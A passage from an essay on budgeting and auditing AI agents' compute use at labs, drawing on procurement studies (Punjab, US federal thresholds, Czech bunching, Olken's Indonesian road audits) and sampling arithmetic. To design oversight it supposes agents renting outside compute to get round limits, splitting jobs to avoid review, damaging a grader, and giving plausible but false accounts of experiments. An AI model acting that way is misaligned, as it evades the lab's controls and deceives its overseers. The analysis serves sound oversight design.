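The objection to hard stops is that they can waste compute that a job has already used. Suppose an agent starts a 48-hour training run on 40 GPUs and a limit stops it after 47 hours, when it has used 1,880 GPU-hours. If the run never saved its progress, the lab loses all 1,880 to avoid using another 40. If it saved every 12 hours, the lab loses the 11 hours since the last save, or 440 GPU-hours. Saving every hour reduces the loss to at most 40 GPU-hours.

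Users of AI models already have this problem on a smaller scale. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen report complaints that usage limits cut off responses partway, wasting much of what users paid for. They have also heard of a student who accidentally used up an entire course's budget, so removing the limits isn't attractive either.

Reservations avoid most of the waste on a cluster. Each job's maximum usage is reserved before it starts, so the software never has to stop a running job for lack of budget. When the budget runs out, the software refuses new jobs and lets the running ones finish. A job can still reach its own time limit. The software could let it reserve more time before then if the balance allows. Otherwise, the job should save its progress and stop.

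The agent also needs compute for itself, so if it spends its last dollar launching an experiment, it can't read the result. *Concordat* limits each response to the tokens that remain and ends a run so that the conversation can continue if a person later adds to the budget. A lab could hold back 5 percent of each budget for the agent to analyze and save its work.

Someone stopping an agent because it is doing harm should cancel its jobs at once and accept the loss. They also have to cancel its subagents' jobs, which could otherwise keep running after the parent stops. The accounting software has to record which agent started which for the budget anyway, so it can use that record to find every subagent.

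### Compute from outside the cluster

A scheduler counts only the jobs that pass through it. An agent that has used all its GPU-hours could still rent machines from a cloud provider or send work to another company's models if it has the credentials. It might do this simply to finish an assigned experiment, without intending to evade the limit.

The largest omission is probably the agents' own use of models. In October, the median OpenAI researcher's agents used $2,400 worth of models a day. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, that equals 960 GPU-hours, compared with the 1,200 that the whole example group uses each day for experiments. A budget that counts only experiments could miss almost half of such a group's costs.

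To include everything in a budget, a lab needs a common unit, most simply dollars, and a single place where agents obtain outside compute. PayPal's gateway does this for models. Staff and applications present an internal credential, and the gateway adds the provider's key without revealing it to them. It keeps a price list for more than 100 models and links each request to the person or application that made it. A lab could put cloud rentals behind a similar service, which would reserve each rental's maximum cost from the agent's budget and refuse any rental without an end time.

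If cloud GPUs cost more than the lab's own, agents should use the lab's cluster first, but a combined budget lets them pay extra to avoid the queue. The lab can set a separate, lower limit on outside spending, or set that limit to zero for agents that never need outside compute.

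## What procurement studies show about discretion, thresholds and audits

Software can enforce agents' budgets, but no lab has published a trial testing whether it gains by giving agents a budget instead of approving each job. Governments have often made a similar change by letting officials buy things without asking first, and economists have measured what happened to prices, contract sizes and missing money.

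### More autonomy for purchasing officers in Punjab

*The allocation of authority in organizations* (Bandiera, Best and colleagues, 2020) reports the most direct test, a field experiment in Punjab, Pakistan. It involved about 600 officers in 26 districts who bought supplies for public offices. Normally, the Accountant General's office had to approve each purchase before the supplier got paid. The researchers randomly gave some officers more autonomy, some a bonus for getting good value, some both, and some neither. Officers with more autonomy received cash to spend without prior approval and, for other purchases, a fixed list of the documents that approvers could demand.

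Autonomy alone lowered prices by 9 percent without lowering quality, while bonuses alone had little effect on average. Autonomy lowered prices most in districts where approvers tended to delay purchases until the end of the financial year, probably because officers could now avoid the delay. Where approvers worked promptly, autonomy made little difference and bonuses lowered prices, since a bonus does little for an officer who can't get purchases approved.

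Unlike experiments, the goods the officers bought were standardised and their prices were easy to compare. The trial was also too short to show how autonomy might change who applies for the job. VoxDev's *Autonomy*, an article about the study, notes that autonomy could attract dishonest officers and recommends combining it with rigorous audits after the purchase.

A lab could start by measuring how long its approvers take, because its agents will gain little from a discretionary budget if they already get answers within minutes.

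### A higher threshold for US federal contracts

In October 2010, the US government raised the limit for simplified purchasing from $100,000 to $150,000. Above the limit, a contracting officer usually has to write an evaluation plan, have a team score formal proposals, and negotiate with the best bidders, who may protest the decision. Below it, the officer can collect informal quotes and choose. Carril (2021), in *Rules Versus Discretion in Public Procurement*, compared contracts from before and after the change, using records from all federal agencies for 2006 to 2016. The comparison leaves out research contracts and the transition year, 2011.

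Carril estimates that the higher limit led to about 4,000 extra contracts a year and raised annual spending on contracts between $50,000 and $300,000 by more than $500 million. About two thirds of the increase in contracts above the old $100,000 limit came from purchases that agencies would not otherwise have made. The rest came from purchases that officers would have trimmed to stay under the old limit. A lab that raises its agents' limit should likewise expect more jobs as well as larger ones.

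Once officers had discretion over contracts between $100,000 and $150,000, cost overruns fell by $2,800 per contract, or 32 percent, and delays fell by 5.7 days, or 7 percent. These measures don't show whether the government got good value. The higher limit also changed which purchases fell into this range, so contracts from before and after the change aren't strictly comparable. But Carril got nearly the same results after adjusting for the product and the office that bought it.

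Carril then built a model in which aligned officers want what their agency wants, while misaligned officers overpay because they are corrupt or inefficient. In the model, strict rules prevent the overpayment but cost the buyer and seller an average of $12,800 per contract. Carril estimates that aligned officers handle more than 82 percent of purchases, which makes the best limit $345,000. If more officers were misaligned, the best limit would be lower.

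A lab can make a similar calculation. At the prices in *TasteVal*, a 15-minute review of a 50 GPU-hour job costs about $30, or 24 percent of the job's $125 cost, compared with about 13 percent for Carril's compliance cost on a $100,000 contract. On cost alone, this favors a limit higher than 50 GPU-hours. But the lab would also need to know how often its agents misuse their discretion, and there is no estimate for that comparable to Carril's 82 percent.

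A more recent overhaul of federal purchasing rules gives officers even more discretion. The Niskanen Center's *The hidden cost of simplicity* agrees that the rules need streamlining, but warns that going too far could fragment them again. A lab would have the same problem if every team wrote its own rules for its agents.

### Contracts just below a limit

In Carril's data, unusually many contracts were worth just under $100,000 before the change and just under $150,000 after it. Economists call this bunching. Auditors often treat it as a warning sign because it can mean that officials are adjusting purchases to avoid scrutiny.

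Palguta and Pertold (2017), in *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts*, studied bunching in the Czech Republic, where a July 2006 reform introduced new limits. Below these limits, officials could invite at least five firms of their choice to bid instead of holding an open auction. The limit for construction was 20 million koruna, about $1 million. The version in Palguta (2016), *Economic Impact of Voting and Procurement Rules*, covers more than 45,000 procurements from 2005 to 2010, worth about $52 billion.

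The study measures bunching in four steps:

1. Sort the contracts by expected value into groups 250,000 koruna wide, and count the contracts in each group.
2. Fit a smooth curve to the counts, ignoring the three groups just below the limit.
3. Use the curve to estimate how many contracts those three groups would contain if the limit did not exist.
4. Subtract the estimate from the real count, and divide the excess by the average number the curve predicts for one group.

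For construction, the excess was 581 contracts, or 9.4 times the number the curve predicted for an average group.

The smooth curve can exaggerate bunching, because officials like round numbers and the limit was one. Even before the reform, Czech construction contracts clustered at roughly every million koruna. Palguta therefore also compares the groups just below the limit with the same groups before the reform, which gives smaller but still substantial estimates.

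| | Construction | Services | Goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excess contracts below the limit | 581 | 501 | 282 |
| Excess compared with an average group | 9.4 times | 3.0 times | 2.0 times |
| Increase after the reform in the group closest to the limit | 156% | 182% | 113% |

Goods showed the least bunching by both methods, perhaps because the expected price of a computer is easier to check than that of a building. The excess construction contracts stayed at 20 million koruna from 2007 to 2010 instead of rising with inflation, so a particular need for projects of that size doesn't explain them.

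This shows that officials responded to the limit, but not why. Some may have wanted to save time or invite firms that had done good work before, and others may have had worse motives. After the reform, construction contracts just below the limit were about three times as likely to go to firms that could hide their owners, an increase of about 3 percentage points. Among contracts just below the limit, those that went to such firms also had higher prices relative to their expected value. But the data don't include the quality of the work, so the higher prices may partly reflect more valuable projects.

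Bunching of contracts just below a spending limit doesn't prove that officers are splitting larger ones. Carril also found bunching among federal offices that bought only once from a given firm in a year, and among those that bought a given product only once. If officers had mainly been splitting large contracts, raising the limit should also have reduced the number of contracts, but the number rose.

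*Procurement with Manipulation* (Coviello, Guglielmo and colleagues) found substantial bunching of Italian public works contracts below similar limits in administrations led by appointed officials, but not in those led by elected ones.

A lab that looks for bunching among its agents' jobs should expect some false alarms. Eight GPUs for six hours, four for twelve and two for a full day all come to 48 GPU-hours, just under the 50 GPU-hour limit in the earlier example. Many jobs might be that size even if the agents didn't know about the limit. The lab can avoid false alarms by recording job sizes for a few weeks before it introduces the limit. It could also randomly assign half its agents a limit of 50 GPU-hours and the other half a limit of 70, then check whether the bunching moves with the limit.

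If it does move, a person still has to read some of the jobs to find out why. An agent that cut an experiment from 60 GPU-hours to 48 may have saved the lab some compute, while one that split a 1,000 GPU-hour run into smaller jobs has avoided a review.

### Audited roads in Indonesia

The best-known experiment on audits, Olken's *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), covered 608 Indonesian villages that were each about to build a road with a government grant. Projects normally had about a 4 percent chance of a government audit. Officials in randomly chosen areas learned before construction that their project would certainly be audited. Auditors would read the results aloud at a public village meeting.

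To measure the missing money, Olken sent separate teams of engineers to every village after construction. They dug ten holes in each road to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel it contained, and surveyed local prices and wages. Olken compared the cost estimate with the village's reported spending. Some material always gets lost during building, so the team also built four short test roads with known amounts of material and measured them the same way.

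About 28 percent of road spending was missing in villages that were not promised an audit, compared with about 19 percent in villages that were. Olken puts the reduction at about eight percentage points, although one version of the calculation gives only 4.8 points, which could be due to chance.

Most of the effect seems to have come from the threat of an audit. Villages that auditors visited both during and after construction did no better than those audited only after the engineers had finished measuring. Elections made the threat more serious. Where the village head faced re-election within two years, the estimates suggest that audits reduced missing spending to about 6 percent.

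The auditors were less successful at finding proof. They reported at least one problem in 90 percent of the villages, but most of the problems were procedural, such as badly kept ledgers or missing receipts. That may be one reason so much money still disappeared when officials knew an audit was coming.

Some officials may also have switched to benefits that the auditors didn't check. In audited villages, relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to have paid work on the road than in other villages, where the overall rate of paid work was about 30 percent. They may have been hired because they were good workers, but Olken found some evidence of favouritism. If a lab audits only GPU-hours, its agents could shift work to model calls or rented machines.

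Audits can also discourage careful procedures. *Distortion by Audit* (Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz, 2024) found that audits in Chile made public bodies less likely to use auctions. Auditors ran more than twice as many checks on an auction as on a comparable direct contract and found twice as many infractions. A lab could make the same mistake with sweeps. If an agent declares a plan for twenty variants, a reviewer can check every job against it and find deviations, which isn't possible if the agent submits twenty unexplained jobs. The lab should therefore count a missing plan as a problem, because otherwise its agents may do better in audits by explaining less.

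Audits may also make other people less watchful. In a separate part of his experiment, Olken tried to get villagers to monitor spending by inviting hundreds of them to the meetings where officials accounted for the money. On average, this had little effect on missing spending. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in *Monitoring Corruption*, reexamined the experiment and found that villagers' participation had a large effect, but only where there was no audit. Similarly, a project lead who knows that somebody else audits the agents' jobs might stop reading them.

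### How many jobs to check

Olken's auditors could visit every village in the audit group. A lab whose agents run 1,400 small jobs a week can probably check only some of them. If it chooses jobs at random, the chance of finding at least one improper job is about

*P* = 1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ

where *f* is the fraction of jobs checked and *k* is the number of improper jobs. This assumes that the reviewer recognises every improper job in the sample.

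Suppose five of the 1,400 jobs are improper. A reviewer who checks 14 jobs (1 percent) has about a 5 percent chance of finding at least one of them. Checking 140 jobs (10 percent) raises the chance to about 41 percent. To reach 95 percent, the reviewer would have to check about 630 jobs, which takes more than 31 hours at three minutes each.

Repeated checks help if the problem continues. If agents ran five new improper jobs every week, checking 10 percent of all jobs would have an 88 percent chance of catching at least one improper job within four weeks. By then, the agents would have run 20 improper jobs, and the reviewer would probably have seen only about two.

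A lab can get more from the same number of checks by choosing jobs that are more likely to be improper or would do more harm. Suppose 140 of the 1,400 jobs are novel, because they use a model, dataset or program that the agents haven't used before. The reviewer spends about 70 percent of the checks on these jobs and the rest on the other 1,260. The gain depends on where the improper jobs are:

| Jobs checked per week | Time at three minutes each | Random sample | Weighted sample, four of the five improper jobs are novel | Weighted sample, none of the five is novel |
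|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 42 minutes | 5% | 26% | 2% |
| 100 | 5 hours | 31% | 94% | 11% |
| 140 | 7 hours | 41% | 99% | 16% |

Checking 100 cases weighted by novelty is far better than checking 140 at random if novelty is a good clue, but much worse than random sampling if it is a bad one. The lab should therefore keep some purely random checks to find out whether its weighting works.

Weighting checks by job size would change nothing in the original example, since all 1,400 jobs use 6 GPU-hours each. Suppose instead that 100 of the jobs use 48 GPU-hours each and the other 1,300 share the remaining 3,600. Checking the 100 large jobs would cover 57 percent of the agents' compute, while a random sample of 100 jobs would cover about 7 percent on average. Checking the largest jobs makes sense for catching waste, but it would miss an agent that used 4 GPU-hours to damage a grader.

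### From officials to agents

Nobody has repeated these experiments with AI agents, so any lesson for a lab is an inference from how people behaved.

Deterrence is the hardest part of auditing to apply to agents, which have no reputations or elections to lose as Indonesian officials did. A lab can lower an agent's limit or withhold its results, but it is unclear whether that would influence the agent's next decision as the prospect of a public meeting influenced a village head. The lab could also train its agents on audit results, but an agent might then learn to produce jobs that look proper to auditors. Audits can still deter the people who give agents their tasks. For the agents themselves, a lab should probably assume that an audit helps only through what it finds and what people fix afterwards. The sampling arithmetic therefore matters more for a lab than it did in Indonesia, where officials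 changed their behaviour before the auditors had found much.

Agents also differ from officials because many of them can be copies of one model. Carril's estimate covers a workforce of more than 35,000 contracting officers, in which careless or corrupt people are mixed with conscientious ones. Copies of the same model with similar instructions may all make the same bad choice. A lab might then have no improper jobs for weeks, and then 140 in a week after it changes the model or the instructions. A random check of just 14 jobs would find at least one of those 140 about 77 percent of the time. The reviewer could then search the logs for the rest, and one correction might fix every copy. A lab should therefore check more jobs just after a change, and shouldn't rely on an earlier model's good record.

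Agents could also adapt to a new rule much faster than people. Bunching in Czech construction took about six months to show up clearly, and in the US, contracts still clustered at both the old and new limits in the first year. An agent can read about a new limit in its instructions and change the size of its next job.

Olken needed engineers to dig up roads to learn how much rock was in them, while the lab's scheduler already records how many GPUs each job held. Software could check the size, owner and file access of all 1,400 jobs, so the sampled audits would only need to examine what each job was for. Those checks would catch most of the kinds of procedural problems that Indonesia's auditors found. But an agent can easily write a plausible explanation for a bad experiment. The equivalent of digging up the road would be to rerun a few jobs, or test the models they produced, and see whether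 the results match the agent's account.

Even with complete records, a reviewer may not recognise an improper job. If reviewers miss half of the improper jobs they read, the chance that checking 140 jobs finds at least one of the five falls from 41 percent to 23 percent. A quick look at every job can work as well as a careful look at a few. Reading all 1,400 jobs for twenty seconds each takes just under eight hours, compared with seven hours for 140 jobs at three minutes each. If the careful reviewer, who sees a tenth of the jobs, recognises 90 percent of the improper ones, the hurried reviewer needs to recognise only 9 percent to do equally well. In Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, testers were above that rate early in a session and below it after fifty prompts.

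A lab can adapt Olken's test roads to measure how often its own reviewers catch improper requests. It could add a few requests it knows are improper to the reviewers' sample, without running them, and count how many the reviewers catch.
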